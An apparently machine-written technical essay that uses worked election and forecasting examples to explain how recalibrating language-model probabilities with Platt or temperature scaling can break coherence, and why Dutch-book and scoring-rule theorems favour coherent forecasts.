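# Calibration and logical coherence in AI probability reports: which to preserve when recalibration sets them against each other

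## Calibration, coherence and where a model's probabilities come from

A large language model can answer a question about an uncertain event with a probability. These probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% occur. They should also be coherent, meaning that the probabilities of related events satisfy the rules of probability. Developers often improve calibration by adjusting each number after the model has produced it, which can damage coherence.

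Recalibrating a model's answers separately can make them incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and users ask an assistant about each of them in separate sessions. The model answers 60%, 25% and 15%, which add up to 100%. Its operator knows from past forecasts that the model's probabilities are too close to 50%, and so applies a correction that moves every answer further from 50%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tests one such correction as a baseline, multiplying the log-odds of each answer by the square root of 3. This changes the three answers to about 67%, 13% and 5%. Over many unrelated questions, the corrected numbers may match outcomes better than the originals did. But these three add up to only 85%, even though one of the candidates is certain to win.

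### Calibration and the Brier score

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if the probability that a prediction is correct, given that its confidence is $p$, equals $p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Finite data cannot verify this exactly, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the fraction of its predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

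Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts. In 60 it states 90%, and 45 of those events happen (75%). In the other 40 it states 60%, and 26 happen (65%). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The result depends on how the forecasts are grouped into bins. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that the calibration error for one set of confidence estimates was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

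The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 when the event occurs and 0.81 when it does not. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting its actual probability. If that probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected penalty is

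$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $p = q$. The second comes from real uncertainty about the outcome, and no choice of report removes it. It equals 0.1875 for a forecaster who guesses blindly among four options and reports 25%. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this value as the baseline for its test of 15 models.

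### Coherence

Many of the papers in this field call coherence "consistency". Most tests of it use four rules:

- **Negation.** The probabilities of an event and of its negation sum to 1.
- **Partition.** If exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities sum to 1.
- **Nesting.** If one event implies another, it cannot be the more probable of the two. Yuan and colleagues give the case of a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote and so also wins by at least 1%.
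- **Conjunction.** The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, so it can exceed neither A's nor B's.

Checking the rules of probability on only a few events at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of three events and 0% to any two of them happening together. These numbers are consistent for any two of the events but not for all three, because the probabilities of events that can't happen together must add up to at most 100%, and these add up to 150%.

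*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a general definition of coherence that applies to such cases. It divides the possible outcomes into atoms, the finest outcomes that the events in question can distinguish. Each atom gets a non-negative probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. The probability of an event is the sum over the atoms in which it occurs. A list of probabilities is coherent if some assignment to the atoms produces it, and the coherent set is the collection of all such lists. A coherent list $p$ therefore satisfies $p = M\pi$, where $\pi$ holds the atoms' probabilities and the matrix $M$ has a 1 wherever an atom belongs to an event and a 0 elsewhere. For the election, the atoms are the three possible winners, and the coherent set is a flat triangle made up of every triple of non-negative numbers that sums to 1. The triple 60/25/15 lies on this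 triangle, but 67/13/5 does not because it sums to 85%.

This geometry provides a way to measure incoherence. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would land in one range, 0.3833 that it would land in the next range, and 0.8167 that it would land in either. The first two probabilities sum to only 0.7833. Raising each of them by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, and every repair must change at least one of the three by at least that much. Andrews and Sarkar use this minimum change as their measure of incoherence. It also equals the sure profit per unit staked that a bettor could make against the model's probabilities. The measure depends on which events the researcher asks about, and adding a question can raise it but never lower it.

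### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

Li, He and Li (2026) write in *Beyond Calibration*, "An LLM has no single probability for an answer." Researchers use three methods to extract one.

At each step, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into token probabilities that sum to 1. For a yes/no question, one can read off the probability that the next token is "yes". Li and colleagues add up the probabilities of the likely tokens that spell "yes" and those that spell "no", then rescale the two totals to sum to 1.

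But these are probabilities of words, and Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that they should not be used as probabilities of events. In their example of a biased coin, a model trained to imitate text will produce "heads" about as often as people write it. A model trained to answer correctly should put all its probability on the more likely side, even if the coin lands that way only 60% of the time. Neither probability is the coin's bias. The model also splits probability between different phrasings of the same outcome, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads".

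Wagner and Abend prefer the verbalized probability, which the model writes out as text ("73%"), because the number then refers to the event itself. This method also works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. However, the answers are coarse and unstable. Li and colleagues collected 960 written answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight distinct values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of the answers. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence on a 0–100 scale and again as one of five verbal labels. The two sets of answers had a rank correlation of 0.13.

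Agreement among samples uses the randomness in a model's output. The researcher asks the same question repeatedly, groups the answers by meaning and takes each group's share as its probability. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses ten samples per question. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use sixteen and state the method's assumption that the spread of sampled answers reflects the model's uncertainty about the world. This assumption sometimes holds. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found these shares well calibrated in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did step-by-step reasoning.

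The three have no settled ranking. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which signal looks better can depend on how it is measured, even when the answers stay the same. The choice of score also matters. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.037 for verbalized confidence and 0.070 for agreement among samples, yet agreement had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Verbalized confidence stayed close to the base rate of 28% correct answers, which kept its calibration error low, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well as agreement did.

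### Why separate questions share no distribution

A language model can give incoherent probabilities even though it is built on a probability distribution, because that distribution is over strings. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the conditional probabilities of a next-token model fix exactly one joint distribution over strings of a given length. But "Will Adams win?" and "Will Baker win?" are different prompts, so the probability of "yes" after one is a different conditional probability from the probability of "yes" after the other. The probability axioms, applied to strings, allow any pair of values. Only their meaning connects the two questions, and no step of the calculation enforces that connection. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also distinguishes the probabilities of token sequences from the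 distribution over states of the world that a user wants. Written percentages are equally unconstrained, since each is a piece of text produced in its own session.

Putting all the options into one question can link their probabilities. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, on items where exactly one of three labels applies. When they asked about each label separately, the three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. When they offered the three labels as options in one question, the probabilities always summed to 1, because Jev normalizes across the options. Users of an assistant mostly don't ask that way. Andrews and Sarkar put one question in each session to mimic questions from different users with no shared context. So the 60%, 25% and 15% in the election example were chosen for convenience, and separate answers can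 fail to sum to 100% even before anyone recalibrates them.

### Recalibration

Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling in 2017, when they found that modern image classifiers were overconfident and that this method largely corrected them. The method divides all of a model's logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen to best fit a held-out set of labelled examples. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even and a value below 1 makes them more extreme, but the top answer never changes. Because the softmax comes after the division, the probabilities of the options within one question still sum to 1. For one network on a standard set of images, calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.

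Platt scaling handles a single yes/no probability. It converts $p$ to log-odds, multiplies by a slope $a$, adds an intercept $b$ and converts back:

$$p' = \sigma\big(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits $a$ and $b$ to a forecasting system's past record; the election example had $a = \sqrt{3}$ and $b = 0$. A slope above 1 extremizes, that is, pushes forecasts away from 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, explain why forecasting systems want this. Language models hedge, they report, often saying something like 60% where 85% would be right, and training on human feedback is the likely cause. Platt scaling is the last step of their system. It is a pointwise map, which sees only the number it adjusts, so it has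 no way to hold three candidates to a total of 100%.

Developers can also train a model to state better-calibrated probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did this with GPT-3 in an early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes prompting and fine-tuning on confidence targets as the two main approaches. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a recent method, CalibSFT, cut calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in its training data. Both figures are for written confidence averaged over repeated answers.

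### Neither property implies the other

Matta and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If 30% of the events in a question set happen, answering 30% every time gives a calibration error of zero. But when asked whether each event will fail to happen, the same forecaster says 30% again, so the two probabilities sum to 60% instead of 100%.

The forecaster is no longer calibrated once the negated questions join the set, because calibration depends on which questions are included. But a forecaster can be calibrated on the larger set and still be incoherent. Suppose it is asked, for each three-way election, whether each candidate will win and whether each will lose. Exactly three of the six statements come true, whoever wins, so a forecaster who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated on all six. Yet its probabilities of winning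 for the three candidates add up to 150%. Its probabilities for winning are too high and those for losing too low, but calibration pools them because they are all 50%. Sorting the questions by form would expose the error. Li and colleagues found Jev's excess this way: it gave an average of 38% to single-label statements, of which exactly a third are true.

Coherence without accuracy is even easier to produce. Andrews and Sarkar describe a dogmatist who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. The dogmatist's probabilities are all 0 or 1 and follow from one distribution, so no set of questions will ever reveal a contradiction. A forecast that gives 100% to the candidate who finishes last in the election is just as coherent.

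A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would be both calibrated and coherent. The operator of an assistant has imperfect answers, given one at a time, and a correction that brings them closer to observed frequencies but makes related answers inconsistent with each other. If the assistant can keep only one of the two properties after the correction, which should it keep?

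## What recalibration does to the probabilities of related propositions

Operators have good reason to recalibrate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits Platt scaling to the probabilities that seven language models reported, separately for each model and subject domain. Calibration error fell for all seven models, and by a factor of 5 to 11 for the four without task-specific training. The models' ability to rank likelier outcomes above less likely ones hardly changed. But Platt scaling adjusts each probability independently of the others, so it preserves only some of the relations between them.

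### Only the identity preserves addition

Let $f$ be a pointwise map that turns a stated probability $p$ into $f(p)$, whatever the question. Suppose events A and B cannot both happen and have probabilities $p$ and $q$. Together with "neither A nor B" they form a partition of three cells. The event "A or B" and the event "neither" form a partition of two. If the recalibrated probabilities are to sum to 1 in both cases, then

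$$f(p) + f(q) + f(1-p-q) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad f(p+q) + f(1-p-q) = 1.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $f(p+q) = f(p) + f(q)$. A certain event must also stay certain, so $f(1) = 1$.

The only map that meets these conditions is $f(p) = p$. If an event with probability 1 is divided into $n$ equally likely cells, their recalibrated probabilities are equal and sum to 1, so $f(1/n) = 1/n$. Adding $k$ of them gives $f(k/n) = k/n$. Any other probability $p$ lies between two fractions that can be chosen as close together as we like. Since $f$ is increasing, $f(p)$ lies between the same two fractions, so $f(p) = p$. The proof doesn't need to assume that $f$ is increasing, because $f(p+q) = f(p) + f(q)$ and $f(q)$ cannot be negative, so $f(p+q)$ is never less than $f(p)$.

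Statisticians know a more general version of this result from work on combining several experts' opinions. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) traces it to McConway (1981) and Wagner (1982). Suppose a rule computes the combined probability of each event only from the experts' probabilities for that event, using the same function for every event. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves that if the combined probabilities are always coherent, the rule must be a weighted average. With a single expert, the weighted average is that expert's number.

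The same paper also considers rules that may use a different function for each event. These allow slightly more, since with one expert the rule can blend the expert's distribution with a fixed one. For the election, an operator could take 80% of each candidate's probability and add 20% of an even three-way split. That turns 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 into about 0.547, 0.267 and 0.187, which still sum to 1. But a blend can only pull forecasts toward the fixed distribution. Forecasts from a model that hedges have to move the other way, and no event-by-event rule can do that coherently.

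### Nesting, negation and conjunction

If one event implies another and has no higher a probability, recalibrating with any increasing map does preserve that order. The map also preserves the order when it is wrong, so it cannot repair a violation and may enlarge one. Yuan and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Platt scaling with slope $\sqrt{3}$ and no intercept leaves the 50% unchanged and lowers the 40% to 33%, so the contradiction grows from 10 percentage points to 17.

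Recalibration is also sure to keep the probabilities of nested events in the right order only if both questions go through the same map. If an operator fits one map for politics and another for economics, and one event is classed under each, the narrower event can end up with a higher probability than the broader one.

Exact negation survives if the map is symmetric about 50%, meaning that $f(1-p) = 1 - f(p)$. Platt scaling without an intercept has this property because an event and its negation have opposite log-odds, and multiplying both by the same slope keeps them opposite. An intercept $b$ shifts both in the same direction. Writing $x$ for the log-odds of $p$ after multiplication by the slope, the two recalibrated probabilities sum to

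$$\sigma(x+b) + \sigma(-x+b) = 1 + \big[\sigma(x+b) - \sigma(x-b)\big].$$

The bracket is zero only when $b = 0$, and it is largest when $p$ is 50%. An intercept of 0.4 moves an event and its negation from 50% each to 60% each.

If the original answers already violate negation, even a symmetric map changes the size of the gap. Suppose a model gives 55% to a candidate's winning and 55% to the same candidate's not winning, so that the sum is 10 points too high. A slope of $\sqrt{3}$ moves both answers to about 58.6%, and the excess grows to 17 points. In general, if the answers are $p$ and $n$, symmetry gives

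$$f(p) + f(n) - 1 = f(p) - f(1-n).$$

The original gap is the distance between $p$ and $1-n$, so recalibration multiplies it by the average slope of $f$ between those two points. The slope peaks at $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, at 50%. It falls to 1 at about 24% and 76%, and to about 0.22 at 5% and 95%. Gaps therefore widen in the middle of the scale and narrow near its ends, and the squared gap can at most triple.

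The map never makes "A and B" more probable than A or B alone, since the conjunction implies each of them. But it does not preserve the multiplication rule, which would require $f(pq) = f(p)f(q)$. The only increasing maps that satisfy this are powers of $p$, and the only power that also preserves negation is $f(p) = p$. Suppose a model gives Adams a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of cutting taxes after a win, and so a 30% chance of doing both. With slope $\sqrt{3}$, these three answers become 67%, 50% and 19%. Asking directly about the conjunction then gives 19%, while multiplying the other two answers gives 33%.

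Choosing a different recalibration map would not remove the contradictions in a model's original probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compares models' direct answers with answers assembled from conditional probabilities. In some models, part of the inconsistency persisted when the questions were reworded, but most of that part varied from item to item. A fixed correction would leave most of it in place, because such a correction can remove only an error that the items share.

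### Partitions of three or more cells

In the election example, the map with slope $\sqrt{3}$ left a total of only 0.846. The shortfall isn't a peculiarity of those numbers. Platt scaling with slope $a$ and no intercept is the same as

$$f(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

Take any coherent partition $p_1, \dots, p_k$ with at least three cells of non-zero probability, and let $a$ be greater than 1. For positive $x$ and $y$, $x^a + y^a$ is less than $(x+y)^a$. This is because the shares $x/(x+y)$ and $y/(x+y)$ sum to 1, and raising each to a power above 1 makes it smaller. Now $1-p_i$ is the sum of all the other cells, so $(1-p_i)^a$ is greater than the sum of their separate powers. Putting this into the denominator gives

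$$f(p_i) < \frac{p_i^a}{p_1^a + \dots + p_k^a}.$$

The right-hand sides sum to 1 over the whole partition, so the recalibrated probabilities sum to less than 1. If $a$ is less than 1, every inequality reverses and the sum exceeds 1. Softening the election forecast with slope $1/\sqrt{3}$ gives 0.558, 0.347 and 0.269, a total of about 1.17.

The error grows with the number of options. With ten equally likely candidates, sharpening with slope $\sqrt{3}$ lowers each from 10% to about 2%, for a total of 22%. Softening with slope $1/\sqrt{3}$ instead raises the total to 220%.

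These results assume that the original answers were coherent. If their total was already too high, sharpening may happen to bring it closer to 100%. The decision model Li and colleagues tested gave single labels an average probability of 38%. Three answers of exactly 38% sum to 114%, and sharpening them with slope $\sqrt{3}$ lowers the total to 90%, so it is 10 points too low instead of 14 points too high. Across the forecasts Yuan and colleagues tested, however, Platt scaling increased partition violations by 28% overall.

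An intercept can correct the total on average, but not in every election. When an operator fits Platt scaling by ordinary logistic regression, the fitted intercept makes the average recalibrated probability equal the observed frequency in the fitting data. If those data consist of complete three-way elections, that frequency is one third, so the totals average 1. With slope $\sqrt{3}$, an intercept of 0.4 restores the total in the example almost exactly, giving 0.751, 0.182 and 0.069. But it gives an evenly matched three-way race a total of only 93%, and the same intercept turned a 50/50 pair of opposites into 60/60.

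Calibration guarantees coherence only on average, so probabilities can still contradict each other in every single case. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that if the answers to each question are calibrated, their averages are coherent. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) derives the addition rule from the requirement that predictions be calibrated across related events. In one of Kato's examples, a predictor always knows whether an event will happen and gives it 100% or 0% accordingly, but gives its negation 50% every time. If the event happens half the time, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities add up to 150% when the event happens and 50% when it doesn't.

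Kato's result also shows a limit on sharpening. If the original answers are coherent in every three-way election, a slope above 1 without an intercept lowers every total below 1. The average total is then also below 1, so the recalibrated answers to at least one of the questions must be miscalibrated. A map may therefore improve calibration over a mixed collection of questions but still be wrong for complete sets of candidates.

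The conflict comes from calibrating one answer at a time. Kato also defines a stricter standard, joint calibration, which compares each answer with how often the event happens among cases that received the same full list of answers. A forecaster that meets this standard is always coherent, because the frequencies within each group come from one distribution. To meet it, recalibration must use all the related answers together.

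### Scaling all the options together

If a model gives probabilities for all the candidates at once, the operator can raise each to the power $a$ and divide by the total:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^a}{p_1^a + \dots + p_k^a}.$$

This is temperature scaling with $a = 1/T$. Mattei and Loureiro show that it can be computed from the probabilities alone, with the same result as from the logits. With $a = \sqrt{3}$, the election forecast becomes 0.763, 0.168 and 0.069. These sum to 1, so the sharpened forecast is coherent.

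The leading candidate's 60% has now become 76%, though. If the operator had asked only whether this candidate would win, with "yes" and "no" as the options, the same method would have given 67%. The result depends on how the question divides up the remaining 40%:

| How the other 40% is divided | Leader after sharpening ($a = \sqrt{3}$) | Leader after softening ($a = 1/\sqrt{3}$) |
|---|---|---|
| One option, "someone else" | 0.669 | 0.558 |
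| Two options, 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.763 | 0.487 |
| Four options of 0.10 | 0.848 | 0.413 |
| Forty options of 0.01 | 0.968 | 0.210 |

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 shrinks small ones by a larger factor than big ones, so the rivals' combined probability falls each time the question splits them into more options. With enough splits, the leader's probability approaches 1. Softening, which uses a power below 1, has the opposite effect. In the example, it puts the leader's probability above 50% when the question groups the two rivals into one option, but not when it lists them separately.

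Any method that sharpens probabilities depends on how the options are divided. A method avoids this dependence if merging options before the adjustment gives the same answer as merging them afterwards. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* calls this the marginalization property and states that it is equivalent to adjusting event by event. So only blends with a fixed distribution have this property, and they cannot sharpen.

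An operator can still choose the finest division of the outcomes, scale the probabilities there, and add them to get every other answer, so that all the answers come from one distribution. But the choice of division affects the numbers, and the operator has to know how each user's question maps onto it. An assistant that receives only "Will Adams win?" doesn't have the list of outcomes this method requires.

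Even before recalibration, some models' probabilities depend on how the answer options are grouped. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested models that give a probability for each option in multiple-choice questions about images. Asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, the smallest model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into a single option, the model gave it 0.31 and gave "center" a higher probability. Across 3,427 merged options, the probability of a merged option was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of its parts. In 31% of cases, it was at least 5 points lower than that of its most probable part alone.

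Temperature scaling barely reduced the inconsistency between related questions. Noh and colleagues fitted one temperature on 400 training items, then compared the probabilities for a regrouped question with the original probabilities summed into the same groups. Half the summed absolute difference between them fell from 14.8 points to 14.6. Normalization made the scaled probabilities for each question sum to 1, but it doesn't link the probabilities of different questions.

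### Recalibrating a cumulative distribution

Ordered quantities such as rainfall or a candidate's vote share allow a better solution. A forecast for such a quantity can be a cumulative distribution $F$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that the outcome is at most $y$. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) recalibrates the whole distribution by applying one increasing map $R$ to $F$.

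To fit $R$, Kuleshov and colleagues record the value of $F$ at the actual outcome for each of a set of past forecasts. For every level $p$, they compute the share of these values that are at most $p$. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the point that the forecasts marked as the 95% level, $R$ maps 95% to 80%. They recommend fitting $R$ by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data. In tests on eight standard data sets, their method lowered calibration error on all eight for a Bayesian neural network and on six for Bayesian linear regression.

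The new forecast is coherent because $R(F(y))$ still rises from 0 to 1. The probability of an interval from $c$ to $d$ is $R(F(d)) - R(F(c))$, and when the intervals cover the whole range, these differences sum to 1. Suppose a forecast gives 15% to a vote share below 45%, 25% to a share from 45% to 50%, and 60% to anything higher. The cumulative probabilities are 15%, 40% and 100%. With the $\sqrt{3}$ map as $R$, they become 4.7%, 33.1% and 100%, so the three ranges get 4.7%, 28.4% and 66.9%. If the forecast had merged the two lower ranges at 40%, the merged range would have received 33.1%, which is the sum of 4.7% and 28.4%.

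This map can sharpen probabilities without breaking addition because it changes an interval's probability according to where the interval lies as well as how probable it is. If the range with 60% had been in the middle, with 25% below it and 15% above, it would have received 82.3% instead of 66.9%. Vote shares have a natural order. Candidates don't, so if an operator listed them alphabetically, which candidates gained probability would depend on that arbitrary order.

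The operator must also recognize how each question is phrased. If $R$ applies to "at most 50%", the probability of "more than 50%" has to be 1 minus the recalibrated probability of "at most 50%". If $R$ were applied to both, the two probabilities would not be guaranteed to sum to 1 unless $R$ is symmetric, meaning $R(1-p) = 1 - R(p)$.

A single map corrects all parts of the distribution together, so errors in its middle and its tails can cancel out in the fitting data. Several maps can also produce a valid distribution if each handles its own part. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) proves this for a range cut into intervals, with a separate increasing map for each interval. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, do it for a single threshold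 $t$, such as the rainfall at which a warning goes out. They recalibrate the probability $P$ of exceeding $t$ to a new value $P'$, and fit another map $s$ to the shape of the distribution above $t$:

$$F'(y) = \begin{cases} (1-P')\,\dfrac{F(y)}{F(t)}, & y \le t,\\[2ex] 1 - P' + P'\, s\!\left(\dfrac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}\right), & y > t. \end{cases}$$

The method rescales the part of the distribution below the threshold by a constant factor, so that its probability and the tail's add up to one. Across eight data sets, this improved calibration at the threshold compared with a single map, but made overall calibration and scores somewhat worse.

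But Shahroudi and Kull fit their method separately for each threshold. Fitting it once for 50 mm of rain and again for 100 mm produces two distributions. Each is coherent, but one may give a higher chance of exceeding 100 mm than the other gives of exceeding 50 mm. Recalibrating a whole distribution prevents contradictions only among probabilities taken from that distribution.

### Temperature scaling of tokens

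Operators of a language model can apply temperature scaling at a lower level, to the logits of every token as the model writes. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When sampled answers were grouped by meaning, the fitted temperatures gave better-calibrated confidences for the groups than the usual fixed settings did. They also beat more flexible methods, such as one that predicts a different temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues argue that a single temperature cannot overfit to filler words.

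At each step the scaled token probabilities still sum to 1, so the model still defines a valid distribution over all the answers it could write to a given prompt. If the prompt asks who will win, the probabilities of the different names add up to at most 100%. Applying temperature scaling to whole answers would give a different distribution. Mattei and Loureiro explain that this would require a sum over every possible sequence of tokens, which is far too many to compute, so in practice the scaling happens one token at a time. They construct a two-token model in which lowering the temperature over part of its range makes the complete sequence more uncertain.

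This guarantee does not hold across separate prompts. Suppose "yes" and "no" are single tokens and the operator rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The log-odds of "yes" is then the difference between the two logits. Dividing both logits by $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$, which is Platt scaling with slope $1/T$ and no intercept. So if an assistant answers a separate yes/no question about each of the three candidates, a temperature of 0.58 reproduces the total of 85%.

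The outcome is even less predictable when "yes" has several spellings. Suppose a model puts 20% on each of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", and 40% on "no". At a temperature of 0.58, the combined probability of the three spellings falls from 60% to 47%, even though a lower temperature should make the more likely answer more likely. The result depends on how the options are divided, as it did with the candidates. If the negated question spreads its probability over the spellings differently, the probabilities of the two answers can also stop summing to 1. The operator can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of each answer's spellings first and then scaling the totals.

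For verbalized probabilities, temperature changes how often the model writes "70%" instead of "80%" but doesn't change what either number means. An operator who wants every "70%" to become "80%" has to adjust the number after the model writes it, most simply with a pointwise map.

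## What the theorems say about accuracy, coherence and calibration

Sharpening the three candidates' probabilities one at a time left them at about 67%, 13% and 5%. An operator might accept the 15-point shortfall from 100% in exchange for better calibration. The Dutch book theorem shows that such incoherence can lose money on bets, and a later theorem about scoring rules shows that it reduces accuracy.

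### The Dutch book theorem

The Dutch book theorem goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a probability as a price for bets. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives a version in which a person's probability for an event $A$ is $\pi$ if the person regards as fair a bet that returns $c(A - \pi)$, where $A$ counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The stake $c$ can be positive or negative, so the person must be willing to take either side. Someone who finds each of several bets fair should also find them fair in combination. The theorem is that a person can avoid combinations that are certain to lose money if, and only if, the person's probabilities are coherent.

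At the sharpened prices, a ticket that pays \$1 if Adams wins costs 66.9 cents, and the tickets for the other two candidates, Baker and Clark, cost 13.0 and 4.7 cents. A bettor who buys all three from the forecaster pays 84.6 cents and collects \$1 whoever wins, so the forecaster loses 15.4 cents. If the three prices added up to more than \$1, the bettor would sell the tickets to the forecaster instead.

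Violations of nesting are just as easy to exploit. Sharpening left one forecaster with 33% for a win by at least 1% of the vote and 50% for a win by at least 5%. A bettor can buy a $1 ticket on the first outcome for 33 cents and sell one on the second for 50. If the sold ticket pays out, the bought one does too, so the bettor keeps at least 17 cents.

The multiplication rule needs bets that both parties call off if a condition fails. In the tax example, sharpening gave 66.9% to Adams's winning, 50% to a tax cut after a win and 18.7% to both. A bettor makes three trades:

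- buy a \$1 ticket on both happening, for 18.7 cents;
- sell a \$1 ticket on the tax cut for 50 cents, with a refund if Adams loses;
- sell half a ticket on Adams's winning, for 33.4 cents.

If Adams loses, the bettor keeps 33.4 − 18.7 = 14.7 cents. The profit is the same if Adams wins, with or without the tax cut.

Coherent prices all come from one probability distribution. Every combination of bets at those prices has an expected return of zero under that distribution, so no combination can lose in every outcome.

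The argument from accuracy doesn't depend on anyone betting against the assistant. Few users will place such bets, and the assistant's operator can refuse them.

### Every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival that always scores better

A forecast gives a probability for each event on a fixed list, and its total penalty is the sum of its penalties for those events. One forecast dominates another if its total penalty is lower in every possible outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent forecast, and that no forecast dominates a coherent one. This holds for any continuous proper scoring rule under which only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. De Finetti had already proved the result for squared error.

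The proof for the Brier score is geometric. Each outcome of the election is a point, (1, 0, 0) if Adams wins, (0, 1, 0) if Baker wins and (0, 0, 1) if Clark wins. The coherent set is the triangle with these points as its corners. The summed Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the winner's corner.

Let $f$ be an incoherent forecast and let $g$ be its projection, the nearest point in the coherent set. Take any corner $v$. The angle at $g$ between the direction of $f$ and the direction of $v$ is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from $g$ towards $v$ would come closer to $f$. That step would stay inside the coherent set, which contains the whole line between any two of its points, so $g$ would not have been the nearest point. An angle of at least 90 degrees means that

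$$\lVert v - f\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert v - g\rVert^2 + \lVert g - f\rVert^2.$$

The projection's penalty is therefore lower by at least the squared distance between the two forecasts, whichever corner is true.

The other half of the theorem follows from propriety. A coherent forecast comes from some distribution, and under that distribution it has the lowest expected penalty. No other forecast can have a lower penalty in every outcome, because its expected penalty would then be lower too.

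In the election, projection divides the missing 15.4 points equally among the candidates, which gives about 0.720, 0.181 and 0.099. (Larger sets of related questions need an optimization algorithm.) The table shows the summed penalties, with the model's original forecast for comparison.

| Winner | Original (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | Sharpened separately (0.669, 0.130, 0.047) | Sharpened, then projected (0.720, 0.181, 0.099) |
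|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.245 | 0.129 | 0.121 |
| Baker | 0.945 | 1.207 | 1.199 |
| Clark | 1.145 | 1.372 | 1.364 |

Projection adds 0.0514 to each of the three probabilities, which lowers the penalty by 3 × 0.0514² = 0.0079 in every row. The same changes can be used as stakes in a Dutch book. A bettor who buys 0.0514 of a ticket on each candidate makes a profit of 0.0514 × 0.154 = 0.0079 whoever wins. By the inequality above, stakes proportional to the projection's changes produce a sure profit against any incoherent forecast.

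The gain can exceed the guaranteed minimum. In an example from Predd and colleagues, event E implies event F, but the forecast is 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F. The nearest coherent forecast assigns 0.75 to both. It lowers the penalty by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only F happens.

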